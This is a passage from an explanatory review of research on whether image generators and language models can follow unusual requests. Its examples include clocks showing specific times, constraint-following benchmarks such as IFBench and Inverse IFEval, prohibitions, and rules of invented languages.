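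When Wei and colleagues then switched this model to training on mathematics, the share of problems it solved on some attempts but not others fell from 34% to under 2% within 20 steps. By then it solved 48% of the problems on every attempt and 51% on none, which left almost nothing for further training to learn from. When they trained on mathematics first, the later instruction training erased much of the mathematical gain unless they held the model close to its earlier state, which also reduced the gain in instruction following. They ran each training configuration only once, so the exact figures could differ in another run.

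### Harder problems than those in training

Two other studies give a more favourable picture of reinforcement learning. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a puzzle in which one must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, one solution is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They trained models only on puzzles with three or four numbers. The table shows how often the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved larger puzzles at least once in 32 attempts:

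| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Five numbers | 2% | 68% |
| Six numbers | 1% | 41% |

The researchers also removed the pattern A/B + C and all its four-number extensions from training. The model still learned to produce the missing patterns and use them correctly. Before training, it could write such expressions but very rarely used them for the right puzzle.

The original model might have solved many of these puzzles if given enough attempts. Its success rate of 2% in 32 attempts corresponds to about 1 in 1,600 per attempt. If every five-number puzzle had that chance, the model would solve nearly all of them in 8,192 attempts. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, so it would actually solve fewer, but many of the puzzles that it learned to solve may already have been in its empirical support as Wu and colleagues define it. Park and colleagues note that the original model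 performed about as well as random guessing, and they leave open whether training improved an existing skill or created a new one. Either way, training made the model much more likely to find a correct answer in the first few attempts.

Accuracy depended on the form of the solution as well as its length. Among four-number expressions with a division at the top level, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 88% of the time when it divided one pair of numbers by another, as in (A + B)/(C + D), but only 61% of the time when it divided a single number by an expression containing the other three, as in A/(B − C/D). Park and colleagues suggest that the model has to commit to the division before it has worked out the difficult part.

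Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, joined ordinary mathematics problems into chains. The answer to the first problem determines a number in the second, so the model has to solve them in order. After training on chains of two, they tested the models on chains of three and compared them with models that had trained on the original single problems:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Trained on single problems | Trained on chains of two |
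|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 69% |
| 8 | 46% | 74% |
| 14 | 70% | 80% |
| 30 | 58% | 78% |

On ordinary reasoning benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 30.3% after training on 12,000 chains, compared with 28.1% after training on single problems. Training on prompts that contained two unconnected problems gave 24.8%, and training on chains with the first answer supplied gave 28.0%. The benefit therefore seems to come from having to find the first answer and then use it.

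A moderate improvement in reliability on each link would be enough to explain the large improvement on the whole chain, so these results do not show that the models gained an ability they completely lacked. If a model solves each link in a chain of three with the same independent probability, an overall success rate of 40% means about 74% per link, and 69% means about 88%. This calculation is rough because links differ in difficulty and errors may not be independent.

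Still, both studies show a way around the sampling limit. The Countdown models never practised on five-number puzzles, so they were never rewarded for solving one, but practice on smaller puzzles made them more likely to produce correct five-number solutions. The clinic's assistant might refer recipe questions to the dietitian so rarely that training on those questions alone would almost never produce a referral to reward. Practice on billing or appointment questions, where it already refers people some of the time, could make recipe referrals more common if the assistant learns a general habit of referring people. Otherwise, the clinic's developer would have to write some correct answers to recipe questions by hand.

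## Commercial image generators asked for unusual pictures

Outsiders can measure how often a commercial image generator follows an unusual request, but they can only guess which combinations were in its training data. Clocks are convenient for testing because the angles of the two hands show whether the image matches the requested time.

### Three clocks in each picture

Cazzaniga requested pictures of three identical clocks in a row, showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in an order that changed between rounds. The clocks were wristwatches, wall clocks or alarm clocks. Each prompt had four versions, which differed only in the request about the time. The first gave no time, and the second gave the times in digits. The third described the hands in words. For 2:35, it put the hour hand "seven twelfths of the way from the 2 to the 3" and the minute hand at the 7. The fourth added a plain drawing of three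 dials with their hands in the right places.

All 52 models on the platform Magnific received the version without a time. The 20 most current models also received the other versions, although two of them don't accept drawings as input. Cazzaniga kept the first picture each request produced. Two AI models, given neither the prompt nor the generator's name, then read the hand positions and agreed on 96% of the dials. A third model settled most of the disagreements, and Cazzaniga settled the rest. A dial counted as correct if the minute hand was within five minutes of the target and the hour hand within 0.6 hours. Hands placed at random would be correct on about one dial in 60.

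These are the results for the current models:

| Request | All three clocks correct | All three clocks at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time | no target | 69% |
| Time in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Hands described in words | 30% | 18% |
| Words and a drawing | 75% | 2% |

The last row covers only 18 models. They scored 38% with digits alone, so the drawing added 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 28 to 45). Describing the hands in words was no better than giving digits. Cazzaniga repeated the study on a second platform with 12 of the same models, and their scores were within a few points of those on the first.

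Many of the successes from text were only approximate. When the tolerances were halved and both readers' measurements had to fall within them, the score for digits dropped from 34% to 19%, while the score with a drawing dropped only from 75% to 69%.

The averages also hide a split between models. With digits, 43% of individual dials were correct. If every dial had the same independent chance, only about 8% of the pictures would have had all three right, instead of 34%. Some models were nearly always right and others nearly always wrong, as this selection shows:

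| Model | Dials at 10:10 when no time was given | Correct pictures: digits | Words | Words and a drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 24 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
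| Krea 2 | 21 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Across the two platforms, OpenAI's GPT 2.5 Sunburst and its faster counterpart, Flare, each received 54 text-only requests and drew the requested time on all 162 clocks. This is strong evidence that they can draw 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, but the study did not test any other times. Nine of the 20 current models never produced a fully correct picture from text.

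These results don't cover OpenAI's newest image models. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI released the 2.5 models on September 8, 2026. Cazzaniga tested them on October 7, and OpenAI had released their successors by November 4, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-Image-2.6 Flare and Sunburst* (gen-ai.news, 2026).

### From words to hand positions

A model might draw a clock showing the wrong time because it ignores the request, its default is too strong, it cannot convert a time into two angles, or it cannot draw hands at those angles.

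In six of the pictures described earlier, the requested time is printed on the dial but the hands stay at 10:10. In one of them, Seedream 4 4K wrote all three requested times in the watches' date windows. These pictures count against the first possibility, because the request clearly reached the generators, but a strong default to 10:10 could still explain them. All six came from a pilot run with an earlier version of the prompt.

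However, the strength of a model's default poorly predicts whether it follows the prompt. Seedream 5 Pro drew 10:10 on nearly every dial when the prompt gave no time, but it drew every time correctly when the prompt gave the times in digits. Ideogram 4.5 rarely drew 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, yet it never got all three clocks right from text. When given a drawing, it succeeded in 7 of 9 pictures on one platform and 17 of 18 on the other. Unless Ideogram defaults to some other hand position, its problem is more likely difficulty translating words into angles than a strong default.

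MAI Image 2.5 and Seedream 5 Lite went from 0 of 9 to 9 of 9 once the request included a drawing, while Krea 2 failed even with the drawing. The first two models can therefore produce the requested picture but fail to work it out from a written description alone. Their success with the drawing doesn't establish that their training data contained clocks at 2:35, since a model might copy angles it has never seen.

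Cazzaniga points out a confound in the comparison. The drawing shows a plain dial as well as the hand positions, and some models copied its flat look. A simpler dial may be easier to draw correctly, or for the AI readers to read. Cazzaniga suggests several controls, such as attaching the same drawing without hands, or a reference in the photographic style of the target, but has not run them.

Güzelant and colleagues avoid this confound by giving a model the angles of the clock hands as numbers. They represent each hand's angle θ by the pair (sin θ, cos θ), so that angles just before and just after 12 o'clock get similar values. A small network turns these numbers into two artificial words, one for each hand, that replace the time in the prompt. The researchers trained this network and a small add-on to Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older generator, on 10,406 clock pictures covering 712 of the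 720 possible hour-and-minute combinations.

They then requested 48 different times in 20 styles and counted a clock as correct only if both hands were within 6° of the target, which is one minute for the minute hand. Three automatic readers gave slightly different scores:

| Version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Correct clocks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| Prompt describing the hands in words | 0.3% to 0.8% |
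| Further training with text only | 0.2% to 0.7% |
| Further training with angles | 63% to 78% |

Adding pictures of nearly every possible time was not enough for Stable Diffusion 2.1. A developer could add a missing configuration to the training data and see no improvement, because the model would still be unable to connect the request to the picture.

The accuracy with angles depended partly on a restriction the researchers added during training, which limited the part of the picture each artificial word could affect. Without it, accuracy was only about 10%, still far above the result for text. The format of the numbers mattered just as much, and accuracy fell below 1% when the network received each angle as a single plain number.

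Other generators also default to 10:10. Güzelant and colleagues found that it was the most common readable time in pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 (34%), Flux.1 (26%), Flux.2 (48%) and Google's first Nano Banana (47%), even though the requested times varied.

### Drawings as a remedy

If a model ignores the time in a prompt for a clock at 2:35, attaching a drawing is probably the best remedy. This is less convenient for other requests, because the user has to know exactly what the unusual arrangement looks like and be able to draw it. The model may also copy the wrong things from the drawing.

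Oshima, Yoshimura and colleagues (2026), in *VIF-Bench*, tested what happens when pictures give conflicting information. Each of their 1,241 tasks combines photographs of the people or things to include with visual instructions, such as boxes for placement or an arrow for the direction of the light. Sometimes a photograph strongly suggests something different from the instruction. For example, the person in it may be lit by neon while the arrow calls for light from another side. Two AI judges scored how well eight generators followed the visual instructions, on a scale of up to 10:

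| Instruction | No conflicting photograph | Conflicting photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of light | 4.67 | 3.46 |
| Direction of wind | 4.43 | 2.99 |
| Orientation of a subject | 3.08 | 2.77 |
| Pose | 3.17 | 3.11 |

The small difference for pose doesn't show that models handle conflicts well, because several scored near the bottom of the scale with or without one. The differences for light and wind are larger and appeared in all eight models, but they may have other causes as well, since the tasks with and without conflicts used different photographs. Still, models seem to treat the details of a reference picture as defaults. For example, someone who attaches a photograph of a watch set to 10:10 and a diagram showing 2:35 may get a picture that still shows 10:10.

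Drawn instructions do not help every model. On a subset of 200 tasks, Oshima and colleagues replaced the visual instructions with text that contained nearly the same information. Nano Banana Pro did better with the drawn instructions, while GPT-Image-1.5 did better with text. With text, both models did better when the description was moderately detailed than when it listed exact coordinates and angles. This could partly explain why Cazzaniga's precise descriptions of the hands worked no better than digits.

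Models that follow drawn instructions well also tend to leave traces of them in the picture. Among the commercial models, Nano Banana Pro scored highest for following visual instructions, at 5.67, but only 6.27 for removing the boxes and arrows. GPT-Image-1.5 scored 4.57 for following the instructions and 9.39 for removing the marks.

### The full wine glass and other odd objects

For a while, the best-known request of this kind was for a wine glass filled to the brim, which OpenAI's DALL-E models kept drawing about half full. In *Why Can't ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user blamed the training pictures, because restaurants almost never fill a wine glass to the top. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this explanation, but it is the same kind as the one for 10:10.

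The problem largely disappeared in OpenAI's products when GPT-4o began generating images in 2025. According to an expert comment from Liverpool Hope University, that model finally filled the glass, and a later poster in the forum thread suggested closing the topic because the newer model had resolved it.

No one seems to have systematically tested the wine glass on current models. In *Follow Up*, an informal post about Google's Nano Banana 2, a user reports that a request for a "full glass of wine" still left space below the rim. This is weak evidence of failure, because a waiter would also call that glass full. The user then asked for wine right up to the brim, which is a better test.

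*Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2025) tested ChatGPT on 17 prompts for unusual pictures in November 2024 and again in July 2025. ChatGPT had up to three attempts at each prompt, and Davis explained what was wrong after each failure. In 2024, it failed on 11 prompts. In 2025, it failed on four of those 11 and on one new prompt. The pictures it drew correctly only in 2025 included a rabbit with four ears, a violin without a bridge and a white bicycle with green wheels.

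Unusual combinations did not cause all of the remaining failures. ChatGPT could not replace an airplane's wings with an eagle's without leaving ordinary wings in place, which looks like a persistent default. But when Davis requested a bicycle without wheels, the final problem was the chain, and the new prompt asked only for a bicycle with both pedals visible, which is an ordinary object that is hard to draw correctly.

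A larger test also suggests that odd pairings are no longer the main difficulty. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on 113 pairs of concepts that rarely occur together. The models scored between 0.80 and 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 for common pairs.

Scenes that contradict how the world works were much harder. Lei and colleagues wrote 1,092 scenarios in three versions: one with the normal rules, one with a changed rule and its visible result spelled out, and one with only the changed rule. Nano Banana Pro scored 0.95, 0.67 and 0.59 on these versions, according to one of two AI judges. The open model Qwen-Image scored 0.83, 0.35 and 0.24. The scoring exaggerates the drop somewhat, because a picture with a changed rule gets zero if the model scored below 0.5 on the normal version of the same scene.

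### Why some newer models succeed

Newer models might draw unusual pictures because developers added suitable training data, because the models interpret text better, or because they plan a picture before drawing it. These changes could also work together.

New training data is an obvious possible explanation for the clock results. The 10:10 problem was publicly known, and a developer can easily render clocks at every minute with accurate captions. OpenAI's models also seem to default to 10:10 less than they used to. When the prompt gave no time, the model that Magnific lists as GPT 1 HQ set all nine of its dials to 10:10, while GPT 1.5 set none to that time. More varied clock pictures in the training data could cause this, but so could a planning step that picks a time before the model starts drawing. Davis's prompts had also circulated since 2022, so OpenAI could have trained on them or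 on similar requests, though there is no evidence that it did.

Better interpretation of text might explain why digits work for only some models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 learned nothing useful from thousands of clocks when the time was given as text, and a model with a stronger language component might have learned more from the same pictures. Lei and colleagues found that all ten open models scored 0.01 to 0.09 higher on scenes with a changed rule when a description replaced the name of an object or attribute. Familiar names therefore seem to trigger familiar pictures, but this accounts for only a small part of the failures.

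Some developers advertise image generators that plan before they draw. OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 plans the composition before it produces any pixels, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*. The best evidence that planning helps comes from BAGEL, an open model that can run with or without written reasoning. With reasoning, its score in Lei and colleagues' test rose from 0.29 to 0.44 when the prompt stated the result of a changed rule, and from 0.16 to 0.30 when it did not. Its score on normal scenes also rose, from 0.80 to 0.88, so the benefit was not specific to unusual pictures.

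A second model can also do the planning. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested generators on 801 prompts chosen for their difficulty. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst met every requirement in 14.9% of its scorable pictures. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, this rose to 33.0%. The largest gain, from 6.5% to 55.8%, was on prompts that leave something to work out, such as 23 dice that add up to 131. The score also rose from 30.4% to 62.2% on prompts that require precise text in the picture and from 23.0% to 33.0% on prompts that contradict common sense, but it fell from 18.4% to 12.5% on spatial and 3D tasks.

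These results make planning a less convincing explanation for the clocks. If GPT-Image-2.5 had already been planning thoroughly, a plan from another model should not have helped it so much, yet Sunburst drew every clock correctly in Cazzaniga's study. This argument is not conclusive because the two studies may have used different settings.

Cazzaniga's descriptions of the hands are another reason for doubt. They specify where each hand should point, as a written plan would, but they did not help the models that failed with digits. A correct plan is of little use if the model can't turn it into a picture. In an example from *UReason* (2026), a model has to show a cup after someone has drunk the iced coffee. The model's own written plan correctly describes the cup as empty except for ice, but its picture still contains brown liquid. Planning could work better if it produced something other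 than text, such as a rough diagram that the system then used as a reference, like the drawings in the clock study. It is unknown whether any of the successful models do this.

Outside testers cannot tell which of these explanations is right, because a new release can change the training data, the language component and the planning at once, and any of these changes could produce a correct clock. Platforms may also rewrite prompts without telling the user. Generating more clocks with the same models would make the success rates more precise but would not show what caused them.

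Some tests could still narrow the possibilities. GPT-Image-2.6 has a setting for the amount of reasoning, according to a help page from Artlist, which offers access to the model. If its clocks got worse with less reasoning, planning would matter for that model, but its ability to carry out the plan might still come from new clock pictures in its training data. Someone could also request a dial divided into seven hours, which a developer is unlikely to have included in training. Success would suggest that the model had learned more than ordinary clocks, but broader improvements in its training data could still explain the result. To get a clear answer, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without each change.

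A model that draws clocks correctly because it trained on extra clock pictures may be no better at other unusual requests, while one that interprets text better should improve on many kinds. The rankings suggest that success on clocks doesn't carry over much to other requests. Nano Banana Pro almost never drew the right times on Magnific, but it scored 23.9% on Hu and colleagues' difficult prompts, well ahead of GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst at 14.9%.

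## Language models given unfamiliar rules or rules that go against habit

Researchers can easily write rules that a language model's developer probably didn't anticipate, and a short program can often check whether the model followed them. A low score is harder to interpret because it can have several causes. The model may never have practised a rule such as "use only words whose length is a prime number", or an instruction such as "choose a wrong answer" may contradict a habit from training. The model may also be able to follow each rule in a prompt separately but fail when given twelve at once. Many tests mix these difficulties, which have different remedies.

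### Constraints that models have not practised

IFEval, the test of length limits and required keywords that Wei and colleagues used, has only 25 constraint templates. Developers can easily train on similar instructions, and some models with just two billion parameters score above 80%. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues tested whether models can also follow unfamiliar constraints. They wrote 58 new ones for a test called IFBench. One requires a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. The researchers added the new constraints to unpublished requests from real users to make 300 prompts.

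GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, scored 82% on IFEval but 29% on IFBench. These results date from July 2025, and the models tested are several generations behind today's.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to the constraints in IFEval. But they chose some of the new constraints for their difficulty, and writing only words of prime length would probably be hard even for a model trained to do it. The gap between scores on the two tests therefore reflects difficulty as well as novelty.

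Their training experiments better separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty. In one, they trained a model on the same types of constraint as the test but with different numbers. For example, the training prompts set a limit of 20 to 40 sentences and the test prompts a limit of 1 to 20. This model consistently scored lower on IFEval than one trained on the test's own ranges. Training on a wider range that included the test's values worked about as well as training on the test's exact range, and often better. All the models took the same test, so its difficulty can't explain these differences.

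The researchers also wrote 29 further constraints for training and combined them with those from IFEval. They used reinforcement learning, with a program checking each answer. The table shows the scores of a Tülu 3 model before and after:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| IFBench | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| IFBench: choice of words | 7.0% | 48.1% |
| IFBench: sentences | 13.3% | 36.7% |
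| IFBench: format | 35.2% | 64.3% |
| IFBench: counting | 45.3% | 53.1% |

More varied training clearly helped with constraints outside the training set, though some of these were similar to constraints in it. A constraint that requires a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence appears in both the training and test sets in almost the same words. Another test constraint requires ten palindromes, while a training constraint requires one. Overlaps like these probably account for only part of the gain.

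The training also made the model worse at answering the question. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one example, a trained model received a maths problem about a flower shop, with a list of words to include, and just repeated those words over and over. Adding a reward for general quality brought the AlpacaEval score back up to 31.6 but left the IFBench score at 30. The model therefore seems to have achieved some of its improvement in obeying constraints by giving worse answers.

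### Familiar tasks with changed rules

The usual way to test whether a model can go against habit comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023). They changed an assumption in familiar tasks so that much the same procedure led to a different answer. For instance, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9. They separately checked whether the models understood the changed assumption. GPT-4 and other models of the time did much worse on the changed tasks, though usually better than chance.

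Base 9 is less familiar than base 10, and it also conflicts with base 10 because the digits look the same. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, separate unfamiliarity from conflict. They gave models programs in a small version of the programming language C and formal rules for what each symbol does, then asked for the final values of the variables. In one version, the rules contradict what the model has learned by exchanging the meanings of common operators, so that + subtracts and < means "greater than". Another version is also unfamiliar but avoids this conflict by replacing the operators with symbols from the rare Caucasian Albanian script, whose meanings a model can learn only from the rules.

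These are the results for short programs written by people:

| Model | Ordinary operators | Unknown symbols | Exchanged operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning step by step | 75% | 56% | 3% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 82% | 71% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 94% | 97% |

In a separate multiple-choice test, most of the models matched the rules to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly, even when the operators were exchanged, so misreading the notation does not explain their failures. Llama followed new definitions more than half the time when the symbols were unknown, but almost never when they already had a meaning. Step-by-step reasoning greatly improved the weaker models' results with ordinary operators but had almost no effect with exchanged ones.

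Results also depend on how a rule is written. The table uses a notation called K. When Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the same exchanged meanings in a more fine-grained notation, QwQ's score fell from 71% to 7%, while o3-mini's rose from 41% to 63%. A single score for following rules that go against habit would hide these differences between notations.

Gemini's success did not extend to longer programs. On randomly generated ones with a median of 794 lines, it scored 69% with ordinary operators and 26% with exchanged ones. Exchanging the operators lowered its score by three points on short programs and 43 on long ones. Some of the larger drop is because long programs leave more room for error, with a median of 86 assignments carried out against nine in the short ones. But if the exchange had caused errors at the same rate per assignment, Gemini would have scored about 52% on the long programs.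 The long programs are also more tangled in other ways, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) used a much simpler task. A model reads the commentary on a penalty shootout in football and names the winner. Under one changed rule, a team scores a point whenever it misses the net. The researchers tested 14 models on 100 matches per set of rules. Both reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra, got every match right. Cheap models without reasoning fell from an average of 98.8% under ordinary rules to 95.6%, and more expensive ones from 93.7% to 84.6%. Only Gemma 2 27B did very badly, falling from 81% to 48%.

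In another version, scoring is normal but the team with the lowest score wins. Each team takes five shots, so the team with fewer hits always wins, just as it does when teams score for misses. The more expensive models averaged 84.6% when misses scored and 91.0% when the lowest score won. GPT-4.1 mini did better when misses scored, with 100% compared with 78%. Both rules reverse the normal result equally, so conflict with ordinary football can't be the whole explanation.

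The models were also less certain in their word choices when they answered wrongly, and Albright and colleagues accept that the wrong answers may be chance errors with no connection to real football. One could check this by counting how many wrong answers named the team that would have won under normal rules. Adding three worked examples to the prompt lowered accuracy, but this also happened under the ordinary rules, where average accuracy fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. The examples came from the half of the matches that were hardest for the models.

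### Instructions that reverse a trained habit

People who write example answers for post-training usually try to make them correct, tidy and well organized. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse IFEval*, looked for conventions of this kind in widely used training sets and wrote eight types of question that reverse them. The test has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. AI judges scored the answers and agreed with human experts 98% of the time. The table gives English scores for three models from 2025:

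| Type of question | o3 (high) | Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | Qwen3-235B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that every option in a multiple-choice question is wrong | 57% | 30% | 35% |
| Include deliberate typing errors | 88% | 84% | 36% |
| Write code without comments | 83% | 80% | 85% |
| Avoid lists or paragraph breaks | 68% | 47% | 22% |
| Answer some easy questions wrongly | 79% | 90% | 22% |
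| Answer a simple question that resembles a standard problem | 71% | 62% | 47% |
| Ignore instructions that the prompt later cancels | 85% | 61% | 59% |
| Answer from a text that contains false statements | 82% | 85% | 52% |
| All questions | 76% | 67% | 40% |

Qwen3-235B Instruct ranked fifth among the compared models on IFEval but only 15th on this test, so a model that follows ordinary constraints well may not follow unusual ones well. The version of the same model that reasons before answering scored 54% overall. Repeated attempts helped even more. When Zhang and colleagues counted the best of 32 answers to each question, four of the five models they tested approached or passed 90%, so these four could usually follow the instruction but did not do so reliably.

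The rows on wrong answers and formatting give clearer evidence than the first two rows of whether a model can follow instructions that go against habit. In the first row, the prompt contains no unusual instruction, and the model has to notice a mistake in the question. In the second, one prompt required three sentences with one, two and three typing errors. Claude put four in the last sentence, so it could make errors on purpose but miscounted them.

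Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, looked at how model size affects this. They tested five Qwen3.5 models with reasoning switched off. First the models answered normally. Then they received the same questions with an instruction to choose a wrong option, give the opposite sentiment of a film review, or double the answer to an arithmetic problem. The table shows how often they still gave the normal answer, counting only questions they had answered correctly the first time:

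| Parameters | Wrong option (school reading test) | Opposite sentiment (film reviews) | Double the answer (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 96% | 94% | 61% |
| 2 billion | 98% | 84% | 22% |
| 4 billion | 81% | 37% | 20% |
| 9 billion | 25% | 50% | 5% |
| 27 billion | 4% | 9% | 18% |

The smallest models almost never followed the instruction in the first two tasks. Larger models did far better, but results did not improve steadily with size. On MultiArith, the largest model returned the undoubled answer more often than the nine-billion-parameter model did. The doubling task also understates the failures, because any number other than the original answer counts as following the instruction, even a wrongly doubled one.

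The wording of an instruction can matter more than its content. On sentences from financial news, the nine-billion-parameter model failed an average of 57% of the time across three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47 points, so it must have followed one wording almost always and ignored another most of the time. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers read the chosen letter from the model's first token, which left it no room to work out the right option and then avoid it. Models that can reason before answering would probably do better.

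### Why "do not say X" can fail

Prohibitions are a common kind of instruction against habit, and an unhelpful one if mentioning the forbidden word makes the model more likely to use it. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The test uses 2,500 questions that each have one natural one-word answer, such as the capital of France. Rana first measured the probability P₀ that the model would give this answer without any prohibition. The model then answered each question 16 times with the word forbidden. The chance of a violation roughly followed the curve

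P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 P₀)),

which rises from about 5% when P₀ is near 0 to about 45% when it is near 1. The stronger the default, the more often it survived the instruction. Individual questions varied widely around this curve, so it is better at predicting averages than single cases.

To test whether naming the forbidden word caused the failures, Rana compared the word's probability with and without the prohibition. The prohibition made the word more likely in 27% of the questions where the model failed and in 13% of those where it obeyed. In another 40% of the failures, it lowered the probability by more than ten points but not by enough, and in the remaining third it changed the probability little. So naming a word can make the model more likely to use it, but more often the instruction is too weak to overcome the default.

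The difference between obeying and failing appeared in roughly the last six of the model's 28 layers. Rana copied the internal state of these layers from a run without the prohibition into a run with it. This made the forbidden word up to 38 percentage points more likely in cases where the model had originally obeyed, and up to 15 points less likely where it had failed. The decrease fits the idea that the prohibition had been promoting the word in those cases. The model's attention to the forbidden word in the prompt did not distinguish the two groups.

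These results come from one small model. The questions are also an extreme case, because a model that can't say "Paris" has no other natural one-word answer. The allergy clinic's rule, by contrast, gives the assistant something to say instead of a recipe. Rana suggests forbidding a category, as in "do not mention any cities", but has not tested whether this works better.

### Many constraints at once

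In August 2026, Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, reported tests of 15 models on prompts with between one and twelve constraints. The constraints came from a pool of 36 types, all of which a program can check, such as avoiding a letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. With k constraints in the prompt, the average share that models met was close to

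72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1).

This is a gentle decline, to about 41% at eight constraints. But the share of answers that met every constraint fell from 71% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and below 2% with eleven. That share dropped below half at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, the best model, and at six for Claude 4.7 Opus. For 12 of the 15 models, it dropped below half at three or fewer.

On the fitted curve, each added constraint cuts the chance of complete success by about 31%, whether it is the second or the seventh. Vasileva calls this decline a phase transition, but the curve has no point where performance suddenly collapses.

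Constraints rarely interfered with each other. For a given number of constraints, a model that failed one was only slightly more likely to fail another (the average correlation was 0.07). A model's chance of meeting all of them is therefore roughly the product of its chances of meeting each one. This doesn't work with averages across models. Raising the average of 41% to the eighth power gives 0.08%, far below the observed 5.7%, because a few models succeed much more often than the rest, as with the pictures of three clocks. Differences in difficulty between constraints have a similar effect.

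Since the failures are nearly independent, choosing constraints that go well together does not help much. Writing a plan first did not help either. Letting models correct their answers, or choosing the best of five attempts, delayed the decline by only one or two constraints. Making the model more reliable on each constraint would help, especially on constraints on the structure of a text, which lost about twice as much of their original success rate per added constraint as those on vocabulary. The scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro may be too low, because these models often left out the tags that marked the final answer, and the program then checked the whole response.

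Models can also have trouble following a set order even with few items. In Ordered CommonGen, a test that Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe published in June 2025, a model must write one sentence using a few given words in a set order. The best of 36 models followed the order only about 75% of the time. Some models wrote the same sentence when given the same words in a different order, which looks more like habit than overload.

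### Mistaking number for novelty

If a model meets each of twelve familiar constraints 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all twelve in only 54% of its answers. The rate would be just as low for a common combination as for a new one, so a low score on a new combination doesn't by itself show that the novelty caused the failures. To find out, a tester needs a comparison with equally many constraints in a familiar combination, or at least the success rate for each constraint by itself.

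Models score lower on IFBench than on IFEval even though IFBench prompts contain at most two constraints and IFEval prompts contain up to three, so the number of constraints does not explain the gap. But one constraint can involve many separate requirements. For example, a model can break a rule about the length of every word at any word. If it gets each word right 99% of the time, only 37% of its 100-word answers will be free of mistakes. A rule that is new to the model and applies to every word can therefore produce a very low score even if the model follows it almost perfectly.

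### Rules of invented languages

A model that could only reproduce familiar patterns of words should fail when a rule calls for text unlike anything in its training data. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues tested this in September 2026 by describing invented languages to GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama base model without instruction training, and Qwen3 with and without reasoning. The prompts explained the rules in ordinary English, with no examples of correct output. Each model produced 50 answers per set of rules.

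A model might produce strange text just because the prompt contains strange text. The researchers therefore compared three prompts for a story of about 20 sentences. The first asks for an ordinary English story. The second also lists letter pairs that are rare in English, but still asks for ordinary English. The third presents the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asks for a story in that language. The table shows the median share of letter pairs in the stories that were on the rare list, after the researchers had removed any surrounding explanation:

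| Model | Ordinary story | Rare pairs listed, English story | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |

Including the pairs in the prompt had a small effect, and instructing the model to use them had a very large one. For Llama, the researchers found no reliable difference between the second and third prompts. This task measures only whether a model uses unusual letter pairs, so a story could score well without consistent vocabulary or grammar.

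Another task required models to add an irrelevant second verb to each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". A stricter version required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning. This goes against a strong pattern, because verbs that occur close together in normal text are usually related in meaning. In all five cases, the pairs were less similar in meaning under the stricter wording, but the models also marked fewer verbs correctly.

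The translation tasks are the hardest and the most convincing. In the first, models translate between two invented systems using about 15 rules. For example, "-qw" marks the past tense in one system and the future in the other, so copying the endings gives the wrong tense. The second has about 17 rules, and its correct answers are mostly numbers and punctuation that share no characters with the prompt, so a model can't get close to them by copying.

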